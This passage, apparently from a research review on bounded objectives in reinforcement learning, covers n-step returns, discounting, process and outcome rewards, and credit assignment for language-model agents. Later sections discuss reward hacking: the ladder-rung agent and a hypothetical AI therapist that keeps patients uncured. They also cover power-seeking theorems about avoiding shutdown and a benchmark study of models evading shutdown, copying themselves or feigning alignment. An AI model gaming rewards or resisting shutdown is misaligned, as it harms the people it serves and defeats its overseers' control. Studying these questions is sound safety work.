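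|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes, 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20-button puzzle, 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle, 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze, 100 million | 36 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 53 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison, because the networks and training objectives were identical apart from the n-step returns. Adding n-step returns raised success from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. It made no difference on the cubes, where only the methods with a two-level policy succeeded. Only SHARSA and a variant of it did reasonably well on all four tasks.

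No method mastered every task, and SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to a billion transitions. With only a million transitions, n-step returns scored zero on both puzzles, while ordinary SAC+BC scored 17% and 9%. This comparison may be unfair, because Park and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the largest dataset.

### The learner's horizon and the goal's horizon

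These results don't show that bounded objectives help, because the agents improved without any change to their goal. The arm still had to place all eight cubes, and partial success still earned nothing. Park and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps. They shortened the chain of estimates through which the agent learned about the distant reward, and the distance between one decision of the upper network and the next.

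A bounded goal would instead, for example, reward the arm only for what it achieved in the next fifty steps. An agent with that goal would have no reason to move a cube out of the way now to reach another one later. SHARSA keeps such instrumental actions worthwhile because it evaluates each subgoal by how much it helps with the final arrangement. The agent can still choose among many routes.

The experiments support half of porby's argument, since standard methods struggle with a distant goal and no reward on the way, even with a billion transitions and no need to explore. But the remedy kept the distant goal and improved the learner, which fits Byrnes's expectation that better algorithms will handle sparse rewards. SHARSA still needed an enormous number of recordings, though, and is far from the efficient learner he has in mind.

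All the agents in the table were also bounded by having to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Without this bound, offline methods tend to choose actions that nobody recorded and whose values the network has overestimated. SHARSA, for example, can pick only from subgoals that its imitating network proposes. The recordings in effect act as a reference policy, and the experiments didn't include an agent without one.

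### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

Discounting gives a more direct test of bounded objectives. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, from the planning horizon, which the designer may choose. The evaluation discount factor, γₑ, determines a policy's score, but the algorithm can plan with a lower γ. Jiang and colleagues ask when this improves the score under γₑ.

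If an agent has an accurate model of its environment, a shorter planning horizon saves computation but can't improve the policy. But an agent usually has to estimate its model from limited experience. Jiang and colleagues showed that a long planning horizon with an estimated model encourages overfitting, in which a learner fits the random noise in its data as well as the real pattern.

Their explanation is based on counting policies. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and let the effects of the actions vary. When γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal, ignoring ties, is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible environment, and those already counted remain so. For γ close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) of them. With ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256, out of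 1,024 possible policies. The more candidates a planner has, the more likely it is that one of them looks best only because of a fluke in the data.

These are another form of the sets N and W in porby's concession. A learner with little data may pick a worse policy from the larger set than from the smaller one.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size, with γₑ = 0.99. As they raised the planning γ, the chosen policy's performance kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real environment it rose and then fell. With more data, the best γ moved closer to 0.99.

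They also proved a limit on the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of each action in each state, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at that γ. The first part is the cost of planning less far ahead and shrinks as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the cost of having an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best compromise usually lies somewhere in between.

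The formula shows why an intermediate value of γ can be best, but it is much too loose for choosing that value in practice. When γₑ = 0.99, no policy can fall short by more than 100 points. Yet at γ = 0.9 the first part of the formula alone comes to 90, and with ten samples of each action the second part can add more than 100.

Later work showed what a lower γ does inside the learning algorithm. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that TD learning with a reduced γ is exactly equivalent to TD learning with the full γₑ plus a penalty on large value estimates. The proof is a rearrangement of the quantity that drives each update. Writing V for the estimated value of the present state and V′ for that of the next,

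r + γV′ − V = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV′ − V − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V].

The first three terms in the square brackets make up an ordinary update with the long horizon and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V towards zero, more strongly the further γ is below γₑ. This pull is a form of regularisation, which keeps a few lucky observations from producing an extreme estimate.

Amit and colleagues confirmed the benefit in small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, and in simulated robots learning from at most 200,000 steps. They judged the robots by total undiscounted reward. A γ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they mention a value as low as 0.8, or a horizon of about five steps.

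A lower γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, because the pull towards zero is weaker for rarely visited states, which often have the least reliable estimates. It also helped less when the agent moved quickly through the whole environment, since even a short recording was then fairly representative.

L₂ regularisation, a standard penalty on large network weights, can also produce this effect. In the gridworlds, using it with the full γₑ worked about as well as lowering γ. For the robots, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse. A designer worried about overfitting can therefore often reduce it without lowering γ.

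Even so, these results come closer to supporting porby's conjecture than the robot experiments of Park and colleagues do. The algorithm optimises a bounded objective, and with little data it finds a policy that does better on the long-term objective than if it had optimised that objective directly. Lowering γ reduces the weight of distant rewards and helps most when data are scarce, whereas n-step returns, the other way of shortening the horizon, keep distant rewards at full weight and gave their largest gains with plenty of data.

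The support is limited to tasks where short-term rewards are a good guide to long-term ones. The simulated robots receive reward continually for moving forward, so a robot that looks five steps ahead still learns to walk. In a hundred-state lock with a reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.8 would make that reward worth about two ten-billionths at the start, and any noise in the estimates would hide it. At γ = 0, which some safety researchers favour, the reward would be worth nothing at the start.

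*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier work. A large γ generally makes a problem harder to solve, partly because the values of good and bad actions can become hard to tell apart, as they are at the start of the lock. But the best policy for a small γ can perform very poorly when judged by a large one.

How much a short planning horizon hurts depends on the environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a 2016 sequel to the work of Jiang and colleagues, identifies features that limit the loss when the model is accurate. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Some of these features concern only the rewards, some only how actions lead from state to state, and some the interaction between the two. A designer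 who doesn't know these features in advance can't work out a safe planning horizon from theory, and Amit and colleagues recommend trying several values of γ for each task and amount of data.

Another option is to raise γ during training, so that the agent starts with a short horizon and looks further ahead as its estimates improve. Amit and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, as a large system trained this way.

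## Does rewarding each step train better than rewarding only the result?

A designer who can't shorten a task can still reward the steps within it. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a finished program passes its tests. A process reward grades individual steps, which makes the objective more bounded because the agent loses reward when it takes a step the grader doesn't approve of.

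Developers of language model agents want process rewards because an agent rewarded only for the result may learn little from long tasks. Suppose a task takes k steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 35% for ten steps and 0.5% for fifty. GRPO updates the model using only differences in reward between attempts in the same group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. On the fifty-step task, this happens in (1 − 0.0052)⁸, or about 96%, of groups of eight attempts and about 72% of groups of 64.

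The few remaining groups are hard to learn from too. Typically one attempt succeeds and seven fail, but about 45 of the 50 steps in each failed attempt were fine, and GRPO gives all 50 the same negative score. Grading every step of the same eight attempts would provide 400 grades, about 35 of them fails.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on how reliably the starting model completes each step. At 95% per step, 7.7% of fifty-step attempts succeed and 53% of groups fail entirely. At 99%, about 60% of attempts succeed and almost no group fails entirely. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake. Agents often can, for example by reading an error message and trying again, and their success rate on long tasks is then much higher than 0.9ᵏ.

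### Learning from totals

Almost every long sequence of actions is unique, which is one reason outcome rewards seem hopeless for long tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this uniqueness matters less than most researchers had assumed. Their main result concerns offline learning from recorded attempts, each marked only with its total reward.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a test of twenty yes-or-no questions at random, and each sheet is marked only with its total score, one point per right answer. About one sheet in a million would have every answer right, so probably none of these do. However, the sheets with the right answer to question 7 will average about one point more than the sheets with the wrong one. Chance typically shifts that difference by only about 0.14 points, so comparing the averages for each question shows which answer is right.

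The method that Jia and colleagues analyse is a general version of this. It looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then gives those estimated rewards to any ordinary offline algorithm. With n recorded attempts of H steps, the error in predicting a policy's return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. C measures how well the recordings cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state. In the test, C is 2, because the perfect candidate always gives the right answer and a random one gives it half the time. The same ratio for whole answer sheets is about a million, and the proof shows that the small number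 is the one that matters.

The condition is that the recordings must include, reasonably often, every situation the policies in question would reach and every action they would take there. Random play on the combination lock doesn't meet this condition because it almost never reaches the last states. Polynomial growth can also still require many recordings. Under this bound, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number needed by eight.

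An agent that collects its own data also has to find the informative situations first. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that outcome rewards are still enough under a condition called coverability. Coverability means that a single dataset could, in principle, cover every policy the agent might adopt, even if the agent doesn't have that dataset. Their algorithm then needs only about H times as many episodes as a comparable one with step rewards. It has to estimate rewards and values together, because an agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck and never collect the data that would correct the model.

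They also constructed a family of problems in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. Episodes last only two steps, the agent already knows what its actions do, and the rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown numbers. To come within ε of the best policy, the agent needs roughly d²/ε² episodes with step rewards, but a number exponential in d with outcome rewards. Step rewards make these problems easy because the formula is simple, but the outcome reward is the sum of the two step rewards, which hides the formula's simple form. The length of a task alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to learn from outcomes.

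In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much more data offline learning needs when only the total reward for each attempt is recorded. With up to one point per step and good coverage, learning from totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded attempts, where H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed error. The corresponding lower limit for step rewards is H³/ε². Ignoring constants, a fifty-step task therefore needs about fifty times as many recordings with totals as with step rewards. The extra factor of H appears even in a simple chain with two actions per step and no uncertainty about where they lead, so it comes entirely from combining H rewards into one total.

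All these results except the two-step counterexample rely on partial credit, since each good step adds to the total. Ren and Xie also considered tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. For these tasks, an offline learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ recordings, even with good coverage. In the test, this would mean stamping each sheet "perfect" or "not perfect". Nearly every sheet would be stamped "not perfect", whatever its answer to question 7.

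Many tasks for language model agents are closer to pass/fail than to partial credit, because the software either works or doesn't. Training on outcomes alone can still work because the model doesn't start by acting at random. If it had a 50% chance of getting each step right, a fifty-step task would take about 10¹⁵ attempts per success. At 90%, it would take about 194. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a good starting model makes the growth slow enough for many useful tasks.

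### Crediting the steps of an agent

The problem is returning as agents' tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A solution to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while an agent that browses the web or repairs software may take over 100 turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds a similar pattern in 1,547 papers on long tasks: a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps.

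One way to reward each step without a separate grader is to judge which actions look important once the result is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HCAPO. After an attempt, HCAPO shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability the model now assigns to each of its actions. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt, and actions that score above average get extra credit on top of the ordinary GRPO score. If the attempt succeeded, HCAPO ignores negative hindsight scores to avoid discouraging steps that may have been harmless.

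Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%.

These are large gains, but HCAPO doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. It multiplies each action's hindsight score by the final reward, so if that reward is always zero, every action's credit is zero too. The method extracts more signal from groups that mix successes and failures. It also rewards only success, so the agent is still free to choose its route. Much of what researchers call step-level training works this way, and its results are evidence about better credit assignment under an open-ended objective, not about bounding one.

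Dividing up credit more finely also adds noise. GiGPO, an earlier method, finds states that several attempts in a group passed through and compares the results of the actions taken there. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded. Under GiGPO's formula, with a reward of 1 for success, B gets an additional score of about +0.38, while the scores for A average about −0.05. Training therefore pushes the model towards B on the evidence of a single attempt, and on average slightly away from A, even though A usually succeeded.

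Such lopsided comparisons become more common as the model improves, because it increasingly repeats certain actions and tries others only occasionally. In one training run, the share of repeated states with lopsided comparisons grew from 9% to 28%, and the reward began to fluctuate late in training. Li and colleagues propose ECPO, which pulls estimates based on few attempts towards the average for the state and gives less weight to states where the same action leads to very different results. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

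| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 87.5 | 64.6 | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| HCAPO | not given | not given | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 71.9 | 91.9 | 74.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any step-level credit. ECPO adds a clear gain for the smaller model. For the larger one, its 1.1-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than the 1.3 points by which GiGPO's score varied between runs. ECPO also cut success on one kind of chore from 91.7% to 81.7%. Both GiGPO and ECPO need attempts to return to recognisably identical states, which happens often in a small simulated house but much less often on the open internet. All these models are small by current standards, so the gains may not carry over to a model that rarely fails.

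Records alone also limit what any method can learn. In Zhang's example, an environment has two hidden states, the agent's action always happens to match the hidden state, and every attempt succeeds. The records fit equally well whether the first or the second action is better on average. To find out which is better, someone would have to restore the environment to its exact earlier condition and try the other action, which is easy in a game but usually impossible on a live website.

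### Why outcome rewards work for reasoning

Training on outcomes alone has worked surprisingly well for reasoning. Zhang credits DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, with showing that GRPO and a simple reward for correct answers could produce long chains of reasoning. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the model's answers averaged about 23,000 tokens. It learned to work through problems at this length even though all the tokens in an answer shared a single score during training.

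DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which are trained to grade each step, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek reported that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step is correct. Using a learned grader also makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining the grader takes further resources. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

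Later measurements of step graders help explain this. A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model continue from each step many times and mark the step as good if some continuations reach the right answer. But a model can correct an error, so it may reach the right answer from a wrong step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared many graders on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. One well-known grader trained on such automatic labels scored 28.9 out of 100, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5.

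TIPS trains a grader without step labels. The grader reads a finished solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Only the verdict earns reward, but GRPO reinforces everything the grader wrote before a correct verdict, including the step marks. Training therefore strengthens careful checking of the steps if that helps the grader reach correct verdicts.

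With 3,200 examples, rewarding only the outcome raised one model of 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. A second model rose from 63.8 to 77.7, but reached only 61.7 when Fan and colleagues trained it on automatic step labels instead. In this comparison, rewarding only the outcome produced better judgements of steps than training on step labels did, because the labels were poor.

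Fan and colleagues also derived a lower limit on how much the model's thinking must reveal about the steps. Measured in bits, it is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict before thinking) − (uncertainty due to remaining errors) − (uncertainty that would remain even if we knew whether each step was correct).

Suppose a quick reading leaves the verdict at fifty-fifty, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the trained model is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so the third term is close to zero and the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the third term were 0.5 bits, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits. Agent tasks are closer to this second case, because an agent can take a wrong step and still succeed, or take sensible steps and fail. The gains on agent tasks were smaller than in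 mathematics. On a test of finding the first error in an agent's work, the better of the two small models improved from 43.7% to 49.1%.

TIPS doesn't show that outcome rewards are enough for long tasks, though, because its model judges existing solutions. A yes-or-no verdict is right about half the time by guessing, and eight guesses would all be wrong in only 0.4% of groups, so the model has something to learn from almost every time. An agent attempting a fifty-step task has no such advantage. But a grader like this could supply cheap step rewards for training that agent.

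Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between outcome and process rewards probably comes from the algorithms, not from too little information in the outcomes. The reasoning results fit that view, since the model often succeeds and can recover from errors in mathematics. The view is less convincing for an agent that never completes its task. Its attempts all earn the same outcome reward, so better credit assignment can't help until some other change, such as an easier version of the task or a reward for partial progress, makes the rewards differ.

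### Paying for means as if they were ends

Rewarding partial progress has its own risk, because an agent may prefer making progress to finishing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how little reward this takes in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. From there, "move" leads to an intermediate state with small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1, but from it the agent can move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

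With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves waits about 100 steps in the common state, spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal, then repeats the cycle. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. This is the best possible policy. The worst policy is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, losing a point at every step.

Now suppose the designer encourages the agent by changing the reward for the intermediate state from −1 to +1, one hundredth of the reward for the goal. The full cycle then earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns exactly 1 per step. The agent therefore does best by never going to the goal, which is the worst available policy under the original reward. In general, staying becomes the best policy when the reward for the intermediate state exceeds Mε/(1 + ε), so the rarer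 the opportunity to reach the goal, the smaller the reward needed to make the agent stay.

A designer can also add the bonus by accident. In a common way of learning a reward function, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the procedure assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent, so they will prefer one that ends a step from the goal, even though nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the clips are single steps from the same starting point, the procedure learns how promising each state is and treats that as the state's reward. In the numerical example, the intermediate state would then give about 97 points more reward per visit than the common state, and the goal about 99 more. An agent could collect the 97 points at every step by staying in the intermediate state.

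This can happen when the agent can't visit the rewarding state often but can easily stay in, or return to, a promising state that isn't rewarding in itself. Some real training runs have met both conditions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have earned no more reward.

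Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that earned reward for each short success might keep the goal at one minute, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect the effect in more complicated environments but have not established how common it is.

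The danger applies to process rewards given for being in a promising position or for repeating a useful step. For example, a grader that rewards each correct step of a proof could encourage a model to write many correct steps that don't help complete it. The danger doesn't apply in the same way to HCAPO, where an action in a failed attempt earns no hindsight credit.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

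A designer can avoid the problem by paying for progress and charging the same amount when the agent loses it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, set out the general form, which researchers call potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which may be a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent goes from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

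F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of an agent riding a bicycle to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent can go forward and back forever, gaining a point each time. In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, the agent similarly rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

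With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and no discounting, a move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

The general proof takes one line. Over an episode, every potential that the agent receives on entering a state cancels against the one it pays on leaving, and the extra rewards add up to

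(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. The sum depends only on where the agent started, so it can't make one policy better than another. The proviso matters: as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, every state in which a finite episode can end must have zero potential. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential instead of at the goal.

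Potential-based shaping also fixes the three-state example, where rewarding the intermediate state was harmful. If that state instead has a potential of 5, the agent gains 5 points on arriving and loses 5 on leaving. With no discounting, staying there adds nothing, so the agent again loses a point at every step until it moves on.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, the return the best policy would earn from there. The extra reward then shows immediately whether an action was as good as the best one available, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead would act well. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. In a related result, Jia and colleagues prove that grading a step by how much better it is than what a given policy would do on average leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas grading it by the total return expected afterwards can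 mislead the agent. In practice the grades are estimates, and Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly with an approximate version of the first kind of grade.

Potential-based shaping doesn't fit well with porby's expectation that objectives with less room for intermediate steps are easier to learn. It adds a reward at every step without changing the best policy or the agent's freedom to find it, so at least some of the advantage of dense rewards must come from the information in them rather than from a limit on the objective. Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment.

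Rewards in current use often lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper about reward functions written by language models, doesn't claim it for its own rewards, which don't have the required form. The paper points out that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes, so the agent puts off finishing. A bonus given once for each milestone can't accumulate like this, but it can still make the agent prefer a worse route that passes more milestones.

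The guarantee is also weaker for language models than the theorem suggests. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, rewards a step by how much it changes the result of a test answer, which is a difference of potentials with γ = 1. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and applies them to whole attempts, so the potentials no longer cancel exactly. *TACO* therefore cites the theorem in support of its method but does not claim that the method leaves the best policy unchanged. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the best policy, not the one that training reaches. A badly chosen potential can keep an agent exploring a dead end for a long time before it discovers that the goal is elsewhere.

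## Does training on results make language models seek power or break rules?

Bounds take effort to design and often reduce capability, so they are worth having only if open-ended training produces the behaviour that designers want to prevent. The best-known reason to expect such behaviour is the instrumental convergence argument, set out by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Whether an agent's goal is to cure a disease or to make paper clips, it will probably achieve more if it stays switched on, controls more money and computing power, and keeps people from changing its goal. Bostrom inferred that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue the same few intermediate goals, which later writers often group together as "power".

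### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as an average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the return of the best policy starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the sum over time to a per-step value. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such states, it is 0.9.

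The theorem is about how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutdown and a room with three places where it can stay for good. If four different rewards are assigned to these four end states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements. An optimal agent that cares about the long run therefore avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is a dead end, and the agent has other places to stay. In Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost ends the game in one final state, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to survive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's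 real score.

The tendency to seek power depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of γ = 0, an optimal agent compares only the rewards of the next states. If shutdown and two rooms are each one step away and their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is the best choice a third of the time, no matter how many options the rooms lead to.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. "Most reward functions" also means most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, whereas designers choose a reward with some care. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

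### From optimal policies to trained ones

Two later papers address this gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and shows that the same tendency appears whenever a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many procedures have this property, including some that learn from experience.

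*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, the "training-compatible" goals that porby hoped frequent grading would narrow down. If the agent later reaches an unfamiliar situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on, and it can't get back from there to any state it saw in training, the training data don't constrain the rewards of the states ahead. Shuffling those rewards always produces another training-compatible goal, so the counting argument applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for n = 9.

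A state counts towards n only if the agent's visits to it, discounted by γ, add up to more than one. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches, all states within 459 steps count at γ = 0.99, and all states within 22 steps count at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 only states one step away count, and at γ = 0 none do. A shorter horizon therefore weakens the argument gradually.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to test them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that training picks the goal at random from the compatible ones. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because training surely makes some goals much more likely than others.

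### Useful for a goal, or pursued by an agent?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. For catastrophe, an agent would also have to want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

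Thorstad also challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland. If agents behaved this way, developers could easily make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, we can learn little about what agents do from the number of states.

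*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is a reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to get it.

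Tarsney concedes that real options seldom nest this neatly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest. An agent that mainly wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, and an agent that wants only one outcome should take the second. We can't predict the choice from any definition of power without some information about the agent's goals. The argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

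Tarsney successfully defends a limited version of the thesis but doesn't argue that real AI systems have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's main objection stands. But the simpler point from the LessWrong debate, that an agent can't finish its task after somebody switches it off, doesn't depend on any counting. Whether training on results teaches a model to act on such incentives is an empirical question.

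### One model at sixteen points in its training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. It is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers released many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with outcome rewards from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right.

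At each of 16 checkpoints, the model answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The questions describe situations in which an AI might evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a computer, deceive people, hide unwanted behaviour or pretend to be aligned. In one, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the model's plan, including any steps people might not notice. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

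| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | Answers out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 19 |
| DPO | 38.2% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 26 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 29 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

Most of the rise happened during DPO, before the model had received any outcome reward. The peak at step 200 may be mostly noise, since the neighbouring checkpoints are six and nine answers lower. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step, compared with about 50% if both had judged at random.

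The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental and 3 started to. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The paper's p-values are inconsistent (0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract, 0.009 and 0.02 in the body), but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share of answers counted as instrumental fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

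He and colleagues had created the benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models with and without outcome training can't isolate the effect of that training, because such models usually also differ in size, data and safety training. Alparslan and colleagues removed most of these differences by studying a single model, OLMo-3, and found that outcome training eventually lowered the rate.

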